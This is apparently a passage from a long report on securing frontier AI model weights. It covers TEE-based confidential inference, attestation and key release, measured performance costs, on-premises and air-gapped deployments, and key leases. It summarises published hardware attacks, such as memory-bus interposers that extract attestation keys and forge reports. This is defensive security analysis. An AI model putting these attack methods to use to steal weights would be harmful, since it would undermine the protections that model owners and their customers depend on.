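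The new policy also contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4 and designed to stop the strongest plausible attackers. Companies subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, so by this standard a developer would have to defend its weights against the cloud providers that host them.

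Outsiders still can't check most of this. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they rely largely on self-reporting. About once a year, Anthropic now commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the protections work.

Self-reporting can fail even when a company is honest. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described how Anthropic had to correct an earlier safety report. The error concerned filters on the model's answers, not the protection of weights, but it shows that Anthropic can overlook a large exception involving outside contractors. This is a reason for caution about Clinton's assurance that the clouds had none.

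OpenAI has published less about what it requires of the companies that host its weights. In a 2024 post on secure infrastructure, it called for accelerators that could prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until they reached the chip, stronger isolation between cloud tenants, and better physical security in data centers. OpenAI presented these as goals for research and investment, not as a description of its existing fleet. Its relationship with Microsoft also differs from Anthropic's. An agreement the two companies announced in October 2025 gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, so Microsoft has little reason to steal them.

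Google mostly serves its Gemini models from data centers it owns and staffs, which avoids the risk from an outside operator but not the risk from insiders. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND security levels from SL2 to SL4, rising with a model's dangerous capabilities, and sets no separate standard for weights held in another company's data centers.

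## Anthropic and Pattern Labs' design for confidential inference

Contracts and audits matter in that dispute because a cloud provider can normally read whatever its machines are running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to prevent this by letting the provider run the model while only a TEE ever holds the weights in readable form. The white paper came out in June 2025, five months before Habryka's post, and gives design principles but no code or test results. The same approach can hide users' prompts from the provider or protect weights on a customer's own servers.

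### From encrypted file to answered request

The owner prepares two things in advance. One is an encrypted file of the weights and architecture, which can sit in ordinary cloud storage. The other is the program that will run inside the TEE, whose fingerprint the owner records. This program is a generic loader that can serve many models. It contains no secrets, since anyone who obtained a copy could take it apart. Serving then works like this:

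1. Software on the host starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. The TEE has no network connection of its own, only a narrow channel to the host.
2. The hardware computes the program's fingerprint. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the hardware signs an attestation report that includes the fingerprint and the public key.
3. The TEE sends this report to a key management service, along with the wrapped data key for the weights. The host relays the messages but can't read them.
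4. The key service verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the ones it accepts. If they match, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back.
5. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.
6. The weights go to the accelerators, and the model starts answering requests that arrive through the host.

A host that intercepts the reply in step 4 gets a data key it can't decrypt, because the private key never leaves the TEE. If the host starts an altered program, the fingerprint changes and the key service refuses the request. The TEE receives only a data key, whereas CryptoTensors sends the master key to the host.

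### What the owner still has to trust

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the TEE, including the host's operating system, the storage and the network. The owner still depends on these components:

| Component | What a failure allows |
|---|---|
| Processor and accelerator, with their firmware | Reading protected memory |
| Keys that sign attestation reports | Forging a report for any program |
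| Software inside the TEE | Taking over the program that holds the weights |
| Build system and its tools | Adding malicious code before anyone records the fingerprint |
| Key service, and everyone who can edit its rules | Releasing the key to an attacker's machine |
| Encryption methods | Decrypting stolen files, perhaps years later |

On Amazon's version, the list also includes the Nitro control program underneath the TEE.

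The software inside the TEE is probably the hardest part to secure. It can include an operating system, the PyTorch machine-learning library and a serving program, and it has to process text from untrusted users. NEAR AI's attacker got in through a serving program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every dependency that the loader doesn't need, which is difficult when developers change the serving software every week to make it faster.

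The key service must also reject old versions with known flaws and TEEs running in debug mode. If engineers fix a flaw but leave the earlier program's fingerprint on the approved list, an attacker who controls a host can start the flawed version, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Debug mode lets the operator inspect the TEE's memory.

The build system needs a separate defense. One option is a reproducible build, in which the model owner and the cloud provider each compile the same source code and check that the results match. The comparison would expose anything added on one party's build machine, but not a flaw in the source code or in a tool that both parties used.

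### Accelerators with and without their own TEE

Accelerators also need the decrypted weights, so a TEE on the processor isn't enough. If an accelerator has its own TEE, the key service can release the key directly to it, and the processor only passes along encrypted data. Alternatively, a TEE on the processor can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs work with a processor TEE in this way.

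An accelerator without its own TEE can be linked to a TEE on the processor if the hardware blocks all other programs from using the accelerator. The data then crosses to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't fully secure. A simpler variant treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE, which gives an attacker more software to exploit.

| Hardware | Protection available |
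|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | One GPU, or a group of eight reserved for one customer |
| NVIDIA B200 and B300 | One GPU, or up to eight with encrypted links between them |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | A full rack of 72 GPUs |
| AMD EPYC processors and MI300X accelerators | A TEE on the processor, but none on the MI300X |
| Google TPUs | Enclaves of Google's own design, which it uses for some Gemini features |
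| Amazon Trainium | Isolation of the whole server through Nitro, with attestation of its software |

Support for groups of GPUs is recent. In August 2025, release notes from NVIDIA (2025) listed the B200 only as a single GPU, and listed groups of eight only for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. On Hopper, the eight GPUs and the switches between them all belong to one customer, and the design treats the links as private. The B200's generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links, so several customers can share the switches.

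In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested this on a server with eight B300 GPUs. Two protected GPUs exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and two customers could run at once without seeing each other's GPUs. But the provider's software configures the switches, and the customer can't get attestation for that software or the routes it sets up. Encryption should keep the traffic unreadable if someone misroutes it, but the customer has to rely on the provider for switching, which a single GPU doesn't need.

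Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model and leave about 460 GB for users' requests. A replica spread over 64 GPUs for speed wouldn't fit inside an eight-GPU boundary but would fit in a Vera Rubin rack. Jain and colleagues note that NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't encrypt the network between racks, and one unprotected machine in the group exposes the part of the model it holds.

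Anthropic serves Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, so it would need at least three versions of this design, with different hardware to trust in each.

### The cost in speed

Confidential mode barely slows arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. Almost all of the slowdown comes from moving data and commands between chips.

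A GPU can't read the processor's protected memory, so everything that passes between them is encrypted and goes through a shared staging area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to a B200. With the serving program vLLM, generating one token for each request in a batch took about 185 commands, so the delays added up to about 2.2 milliseconds. This step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and throughput fell by a third.

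The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less for larger models and larger batches, where each step takes longer. Engineers can also reduce the slowdown by recording the whole sequence of commands and submitting it to the GPU at once. In an artificial test, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Waiting for copies can add even more delay than the commands. Serving software usually copies finished tokens back to the processor while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the processor has to wait for that copy to finish, and the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate thread, which removed nearly all of the performance loss on a single GPU.

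When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them reduces link bandwidth by about 10% to 18%. The effect on the model's overall speed depends on how often the GPUs exchange results. Processing a prompt involves a lot of traffic, so the relative slowdown is greatest for short answers, where generation takes up less of the total time.

| Hardware and setup | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
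|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s, tuned software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), 2,048-token answers | 3% |
| 4 B200s, tuned software | Same | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s, tuned software | Same model, 256-token answers | 14% |
| 8 B200s, tuned software | Qwen3.5-397B, 4,000-token prompts | 11% |
| 8 B200s, tuned software | Same model, 32,000-token prompts | 2% |
| 1 B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% |
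| 1 B300, default settings | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21% |
| 1 B300, one setting changed | Same | 9% |
| 1 H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| 1 H100 on Google Cloud | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 figures from Yin and Wang. The H100 figures are calculated from measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026). They published larger gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the lost throughput by the slower, confidential speed instead of the normal one. Some of the disagreement between published overheads therefore comes from how they are calculated.

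Most of the rest comes from software, answer length and load. Yin and Wang lost only 1% when they sent requests to GPT-OSS-120B at a fixed rate that left the GPU partly idle. The 21% figure came from the same B300 server, so a company could accurately quote either number. A well-tuned frontier service is probably closer to the low single digits, because its models are large and its engineers can modify the serving software.

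Users may notice the latency more than the lost throughput. On the H100, the time to first token rose by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the B300, the average gap between tokens grew from 23.6 to 31.1 milliseconds with default settings. The increase was much smaller for a 120-billion-weight model on one B200, where the time to first token rose by 4%, from 1,286 to 1,337 milliseconds, under a load of 64 requests at once.

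Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, which develops confidential computing software, so both pairs have an interest in showing that the overhead is manageable. Many of the B300 results come from single runs, and none of the tests covers a trillion-weight model or a replica that spans several hosts.

Losing even a small percentage of output is expensive in a large fleet. A million H100-equivalents at $2 an hour cost about $17.5 billion a year, so a 3% loss would waste about $530 million and a 15% loss $2.6 billion. Yin and Wang also found that the same software lost about 10% on a slower GPU and 26% on the B300, because a faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for data. A newer standard, TDISP, would let accelerators exchange data directly with protected memory, but it wasn't available on the systems in either Blackwell study.

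Confidential mode makes operations harder in other ways. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 took 287 seconds with the default loader. Yin and Wang reduced this to 8.4 seconds by preparing several parallel channels in advance. Network cards can't write directly into protected GPU memory, so fast methods like fabric-lib's wouldn't work unchanged. NVIDIA also disables its detailed GPU profiling tools because they could reveal protected data, so engineers have less information when a replica runs slowly.

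### Attacks on the hardware

Jain and colleagues, as well as Yin and Wang, report that NVIDIA's confidential mode controls access to GPU memory but leaves the contents unencrypted. Encrypting every read would slow inference too much. Someone who got past the access controls, or read the memory chips directly, would therefore find usable weights. Asad and Grunseid, by contrast, say the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they tested speed, not security.

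Outsiders have trouble checking how strong those controls are because NVIDIA's design is proprietary and very complex. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) had to reconstruct how the system works.

The processor encrypts its memory, but in 2025 researchers broke the TEEs that rely on this encryption in three separate attacks. Each used an interposer, a small device that fits between a memory module and its slot. These processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, so an observer can recognize repeated values and gradually work out secrets without breaking the cipher.

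| Attack | Memory type | What the device did |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Watched encrypted memory traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirected memory accesses |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, used in newer servers | Watched encrypted memory traffic |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put the cost of the WireTap and Battering RAM devices at $50 to $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

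TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for key release because Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for programs running outside any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer while running the workload unprotected.

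An attacker could therefore do the physical work on a server they own and send a forged report to a key service elsewhere. They would still need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to a key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor. Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only specific processors in known, secure locations. This is practical for a company with a fixed fleet, but it doesn't stop an insider who attaches a device to an approved machine.

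The chipmakers consistently replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside what their products are meant to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated this position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave it as the reason for planning no mitigations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had all responded to Battering RAM the same way. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also pointed to an additional memory-encryption feature on some of its processors and urged customers to secure their machines physically.

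Software updates can't fix the underlying weakness. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it couldn't change the memory encryption through an update, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. The simplest defense is to keep attackers away from the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already do this well against outsiders.

That defense is of little use to a developer worried about the cloud provider itself. In Habryka's scenario, the chipmakers would rely on the thief for physical security. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's requirements for TEEs at SL4 and above include protection against physical attacks. The processors in these experiments don't meet that requirement.

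Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a 2026 attack that let a malicious cloud host read and alter the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD processors and forge their attestation reports. The attack worked every time, but AMD has released fixes for it, unlike for the interposer attacks. A month later, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a software method for extracting the secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. A key service should therefore also check the processor's generation and firmware, and may need to refuse older models.

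TEEs are still useful despite these results. A system administrator with a remote login would need a working exploit for an up-to-date TEE, and a technician would need equipment, time at the machine and considerable skill. Without a TEE, either might only need to copy memory.

### CloakLM

CloakLM, the memory-scrambling defense that Jain and colleagues released in June 2026, addresses the unencrypted weights in GPU memory. It assumes that the host and all its software are trustworthy and that the attacker can only capture raw data from outside them. This is almost the reverse of a TEE's threat model, in which the host is untrusted.

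The program loads the model's layers in random order, scatters each block of weights across non-adjacent 2-megabyte pages of memory, and sends dummy traffic over the link between processor and GPU. The serving program keeps a map of where the weights are stored, so the model still works normally. In tests on L40S GPUs, the share of a model's memory in physically contiguous blocks fell from over 90% to under 3%.

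Without CloakLM, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a Llama model from a memory capture in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't reconstruct even a 64 MB model in the same time. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer to test against.

In tests on models of 8 to 30 billion weights, latency did not measurably increase once a model was running. Scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic slowed loading by 9 seconds for the smallest model and 35.5 seconds for the largest, or a little over a second per billion weights. At that rate, a trillion-weight model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, though spreading it over more GPUs and links might reduce the delay.

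The evidence for security is weaker than the evidence for speed. Jain and colleagues aimed to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model, but an eight-hour test is far too short to show that they did. They also used existing attacks, which weren't designed to undo the scattering. Each 2-megabyte page still holds real weights, and a capable state could look for statistical patterns that reveal which pages belong together. For the attack on the processor–GPU link, the researchers simulated the probe in software and tested a small image classifier, not a language model.

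An attacker who controls the host, its firmware, or the software that manages virtual machines can read the map. CloakLM therefore can't protect weights from a cloud provider's privileged administrators. It might help inside a TEE, where the map would be harder to reach and the scattering would make a raw capture of GPU memory less useful.

### What is known about production use

Little is public about whether frontier developers serve their main models this way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't claim in their white paper that Claude runs on such a system. When announcing the paper, Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, described confidential computing as an "emerging" way to secure weights. Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without confidential computing, and attribute this to latency overheads of roughly 10% to 20%. The better results on Blackwell weaken that explanation for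 large models, but older chips and accelerators from other manufacturers remain in wide use.

The closest public examples, such as the attestation in Amazon's Mantle, implement only part of the design. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs in a sealed environment for some phone features. Google built it to keep users' data from its own staff, but it also helps protect the weights because they are inside the same boundary. However, Google designs the accelerators, writes the software and runs the data centers, so an outsider has to trust Google for nearly everything.

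### The key service as a target and a cause of outages

Once every host needs permission to decrypt the weights, the service that gives permission becomes one of the most valuable targets in the fleet. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to put it:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Easy to set up, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider, or someone who hijacks the owner's administrator account, can change the rules |
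| A server the model owner controls | The cloud provider can't change the rules | The owner must build a secure service and connect it to every site |
| Inside a TEE | The key never leaves protected hardware | The service may lose its keys when it restarts |

The provider's own service is the most convenient choice but undermines the purpose of the design. An intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account can, without attacking the TEE, find the encrypted file, add their own machine to the permitted list and request the key. Requiring several people to approve any change to the rules would help against this intruder, but not against the company that runs the service.

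Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the service to run inside a TEE. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the service would have to stay on and keep its keys in encrypted memory, where a power cut could erase them. To avoid losing the keys, the owner would need to run copies of the service in several places, and each copy could also leak the keys.

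A single key service for the whole fleet is a shared cause, c, in the exposure formula. Giving each region its own service limits the damage from an outage or from a mistake in one region's rules. Like other forms of regional isolation, this does less to prevent theft.

Replicas need the key service only when they start or restart, so a short outage may go unnoticed when few are doing so. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline until someone needs it. This could work for a model with a few replicas, but if each of 16,000 replicas restarted once a month, the service would get a request about every three minutes.

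Attestation can also reject healthy machines. NVIDIA warned that Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a legitimate repair that permanently switched off a faulty memory channel. The repair changed the hardware's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognize the new values as valid. If one GPU in a thousand had such a repair and each replica used 64 GPUs, about 6% of replicas (1 − 0.999^64) would contain at least one repaired GPU. In a fleet of 16,000 replicas, nearly 1,000 could not restart until engineers updated the driver or replaced the GPU.

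Urgent security fixes create a similar problem. Each new version of the serving program has a new fingerprint, so the key service has to accept both the old and new versions while the update spreads. If engineers remove the old fingerprint early, any host that crashes before its update can't restart, but while the service still accepts it, an attacker can start the flawed version and obtain the key. For a flaw that lets outsiders run code, removing the old fingerprint early is usually better, provided the fleet has enough spare capacity to cover the hosts that drop out.

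## Proprietary weights on customers' own servers

Some banks, hospitals and governments won't send their data to another company's data center, so a developer that wants their business has to send the model to them. The customer, who must not be able to read the weights, then owns the building, the power supply and the network. The customer also controls the guards, cameras, visitor logs and egress limits, so the developer can't rely on these to stop the customer from taking the weights. A cap on outgoing traffic, for example, doesn't prevent the customer from removing a disk. The developer has to rely on encryption, protected hardware and a contract.

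The number of trust domains also grows with sales. If each customer carried a 1% risk per year of losing the weights (an invented figure), the chance of a loss in a given year would be 18% with 20 customers and 63% with 100. Most banks have no use for stolen weights, but a thief could bribe a bank's technicians, and a government could order a company on its territory to open the server room. Mistral lost miqu-1-70b through an employee of one customer.

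### Who controls what in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026, is a blueprint for running proprietary models on customers' own servers. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, the aim is for the model's owner to keep exclusive control of the weights while the customer keeps its data in-house and avoids paying per token.

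The owner ships the encrypted weights and a sealed virtual machine, which runs as a TEE on the customer's host. The virtual machine contains the serving program, the software that collects attestation evidence and little else, and nobody can log in to it remotely. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties, of which these four matter most for the weights:

| Party | Controls | Should never get |
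|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Weights, contents of the virtual machine, rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer's data owner | What data goes in, where answers go, what the logs keep | Weights and keys |
| Operator of the machines, often the customer | Hosts, firmware, network and power | Weights, keys and the virtual machine's memory |
| Key-release authority | List of approved fingerprints, key service | Administration of the hosts |

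Attestation and key release work much as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, with evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The main difference is that the keys are kept on the customer's premises. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model owner loads them, along with the release rules, into a key service there. NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against a compromised administrator of that service, so the model owner needs to know who the administrators are. If they are the customer's staff, and one person can change the rules alone, the encryption gives the weights very little protection.

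The tested version uses software from the security company Fortanix to check the evidence and hold the keys. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* leaves the exact arrangement to each deployment, but gives the model owner control of the rules for the keys and the customer control of the infrastructure.

The customer has to trust the model owner too. The sealed virtual machine could contain code that copies the customer's data, and NVIDIA's design doesn't prevent this. The customer's main protection is its own firewall. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lets the virtual machine connect out to the key service, a software registry and a source of GPU verification data, and blocks the wider internet. Customers with very sensitive data may also ask for a source code review or a reproducible build.

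NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels as well. Guards partly make up for that in a cloud data center, but a dishonest customer can attach an interposer to a server on its own site and spend months on the attack. Researchers have already used software alone to break attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, which is on the list of supported processors.

The tested hardware is also small for a frontier model. Each server has eight GPUs with 96 GB of memory apiece, and the template gives each virtual machine one GPU. At one byte per weight, that limits a model to fewer than 96 billion weights. The blueprint supports larger GPUs, including the H200 and B200, but each virtual machine in the example NVIDIA describes in detail has only about a tenth of the memory needed for a trillion-weight model.

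### Updates and revocation

The model owner must approve a new fingerprint after any change to the virtual machine's kernel, drivers or serving program, and sometimes after a firmware update on the customer's host. The two companies therefore must coordinate maintenance, or a routine update by the customer could stop the model from restarting. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises keeping the old fingerprints in case an update must be reversed. If the update fixed a security flaw, the owner should keep the old fingerprints only as a record.

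In an emergency, the customer's operators can relaunch the virtual machine, but this gives them no key and no way to log in. Under NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, they can see only measures such as speed, errors and attestation results.

The model owner cuts off a customer by disabling the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tests this by checking that decryption fails "during boot or startup". A customer who never restarts the virtual machine could therefore keep using the model unless the owner has built in a later check. The order to disable the key also has to reach a key service inside the customer's building, over a network where the customer can block it.

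### Gemini in customers' buildings

Google sells Gemini for use on customers' premises through Google Distributed Cloud, in connected and air-gapped versions. For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight H200 GPUs, built to an exact parts list, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google then manages the software while the customer maintains the hardware, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.

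According to Google Cloud's *Installation requirements*, the customer sends Google the server's service tag and disk identifiers before installation, so Google can tie a deployment to a particular machine. Chuang and colleagues advised something similar after TEE.fail, but here the location belongs to the customer. The parts list also includes a Dell service that lets the customer keep its old hard drives. This helps keep the customer's data private, but it also leaves the customer with any encrypted model files on a failed drive.

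The server needs a constant internet connection to keep sending Google proof of its state. If this signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines holding the model shut down until it returns, according to Google Cloud's *How it works*. The only model listed there is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from 2025. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of the latest Flash models on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in April 2026.

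The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies, and Google or a trusted partner can manage it. It takes up at least four racks, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. Gemini became generally available on it in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google designed this version to stay disconnected permanently, so it can't depend on a signal every 30 minutes. Google gains control over the hardware but can't switch the model off remotely.

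In April 2026, Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, announced a third arrangement, in which a single Dell server with eight GPUs runs Gemini without a connection, in Cirrascale's data centers or the customer's. In VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, called the product "full blown Gemini". He said the model exists only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone tampers with the protected hardware, the server shuts down, records the violation and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. New models arrive over a private connection or on a replacement server.

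Cirrascale's disconnected Dell server fits neither version that Google describes, since the connected version needs constant internet access and the air-gapped version runs on Google's hardware. If the weights were only in memory, a disconnected server also couldn't reload them after a power cut, so Driggers may have meant the decrypted weights, with an encrypted copy on disk. VentureBeat's conclusion that even physical possession of the server doesn't give access to the model is too strong, since the interposer attacks were designed for someone who possesses the server. A device that passively monitors memory traffic may go undetected and so not trigger the tamper response.

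### Cohere's encrypted vault

The Canadian developer Cohere uses similar hardware for a different purpose. Its Model Vault Encrypted service is meant to keep a customer's prompts and answers hidden from both Cohere and the cloud provider, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. Cohere operates the service on the provider's machines, each of which serves one customer.

In NVIDIA's design, the machine must pass the model owner's check before it receives the key to the weights, whereas in Cohere's it must pass a check by the customer's software before that software sends any data. An Intel service verifies the evidence for Cohere's check. Cohere can support that evidence partly by opening its build process and the software inside the TEE to inspection. Cohere does not promise in its security model to keep the weights from the cloud provider, although loading them inside the TEE should make them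 harder to steal.

Cohere lists four remaining risks:

- side-channel attacks on the TEE;
- attacks that need deep physical access, such as probing a chip;
- observation of traffic, including its timing and size and which model a customer calls;
- loss of service, because the cloud provider can stop the machine at any time.

It also concedes that some firmware from the hardware maker and the cloud provider is closed, so customers can confirm its version but can't inspect it. The physical risk to a customer using Cohere's service comes from the cloud provider's staff, but if a developer used the same hardware to protect weights on a customer's site, the risk would come from the customer.

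| Deployment | Who provides the hardware | Who runs the service | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's blueprint | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | To the key service, which can be on site |
| Gemini, connected | Customer | Google manages the software | Constant, with a 30-minute limit |
| Gemini, air-gapped | Google | Google or a partner | None |
| Gemini from Cirrascale | Customer or Cirrascale | Cirrascale | Only for new models, or never if it swaps servers |
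| Cohere's vault | Cloud provider | Cohere | Customer connects over a network |

### The Weight Custody Manifest

Without a common format, a developer with many customers would have to negotiate and build the release rules separately for each type of hardware. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. The developer signs a list of conditions, and a key broker releases the decryption key only to machines that prove they meet them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique said that the standard "protects the model from the customer", whereas existing products protect the customer.

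OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, pointed out that the public version proves much less. It runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the public test suite pass, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU. They show that the protocol's logic works as written, but they don't test whether a real chip would enforce it.

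Even OPAQUE's hardware tests ran partly in large clouds, where the machines' owner had no reason to attack them. The broker also can't detect a report signed with an extracted attestation key, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this. The standard could make release rules easier to write and compare, but the weights would be no safer than the hardware they run on.

### Short and long key leases

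Revocation fails if the customer can block the revocation message. A lease avoids this by letting the protected program use the key only for a fixed time, after which it must renew the lease or erase the key and weights and stop. A customer who cuts the connection also prevents renewal, so the program stops when the lease expires. Google's 30-minute limit works like a very short lease, while a key that NVIDIA's blueprint checks only at startup is in effect a lease that lasts as long as the machine stays on.

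The cost is reliability. Suppose a customer's connection fails 13 times a year: ten times for 10 minutes, twice for two hours and once for 12 hours. If the program renews its lease continuously, so that the full term remains when the connection drops, the results are:

| Lease | Service lost per year | Longest use after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 14.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
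| 24 hours | None | 24 hours |
| 30 days | None | 30 days |

Fourteen and a half hours is only 0.17% of a year, but most of it would come in one long stretch, which a hospital might find unacceptable. Short leases also create a shared point of failure. If the owner's renewal service went down for an hour, every customer on a 30-minute lease would lose the model at about the same time. An attacker could cause this by flooding the service with traffic.

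How much security an owner gains by shortening the lease from 24 hours to 30 minutes depends on the threat. A lease doesn't recover weights that a customer has already extracted, and someone with a working attack on the hardware might need only minutes to copy them. A customer can also keep renewing the lease while probing the machine. Leases are more useful when a contract ends, when a government restricts exports or when researchers publish a new attack on a TEE. In the last case, the owner can refuse renewals until customers install a fix, but a 24-hour lease gives a prepared attacker up to a day to use the flaw.

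For most customers, a lease of about a day therefore seems a better compromise than 30 minutes, unless the model is dangerous enough to justify the interruptions. The program also needs a clock that the customer can't set back. Whoever runs the network can forge ordinary internet time signals, so the program should rely on a protected timer in the processor.

Air-gapped sites, including classified government ones, can't renew a lease over a network. Someone could bring a signed renewal on a physical device every few months, or the supplier could replace the whole server, as Cirrascale offers to do. Both methods let the model's owner withdraw it at regular intervals, but revoking access in between would need the customer's cooperation.

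### Which developers offer this

Google is the clearest example of a frontier developer that puts closed weights on customers' premises. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is another. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes Dell and SpaceXAI using Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, but doesn't name the models. Smaller developers also do this, including Deepgram, which makes speech models.

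Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises deployment of their latest models in spring 2025, according to TechTarget. Either may have changed its position since. Microsoft offered ways to bring its cloud interfaces closer to customers' data, but no on-premises version of its Azure OpenAI service. Driggers expected other frontier developers to follow Google, but had an interest in saying so as a seller of such servers.

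Google's documentation suggests that a developer can limit the risk by sending customers a smaller model and keeping the most capable one in its own data centers. A theft would then do the developer less harm, and a small model fits on one server, so there are no links between hosts to protect. However, customers with the most sensitive data have to choose between a weaker model on their own servers and a stronger one in the developer's data centers.

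## Frontier models in classified and air-gapped government clouds

Amazon and Microsoft run clouds solely for US intelligence agencies and the military. These clouds have no connection to the internet and can hold a frontier model at full size. To run a model there, its developer has to send a copy of the weights into data centers that few of its own employees may enter.

### The main deployments

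In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, then 14 months old, into an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies, as Fortune (2024) reported. It was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

Anthropic followed in June 2024, listing two Claude models in Amazon's marketplace for the intelligence agencies. That November the data-analysis company Palantir began offering Claude, hosted by Amazon, for work classified up to Secret. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

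In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a government-owned supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that Venado was running o3 on a classified network.

In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of AI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's award was worth up to $200 million over two years. The awards alone didn't put a model on a classified network, because that requires separate security approval.

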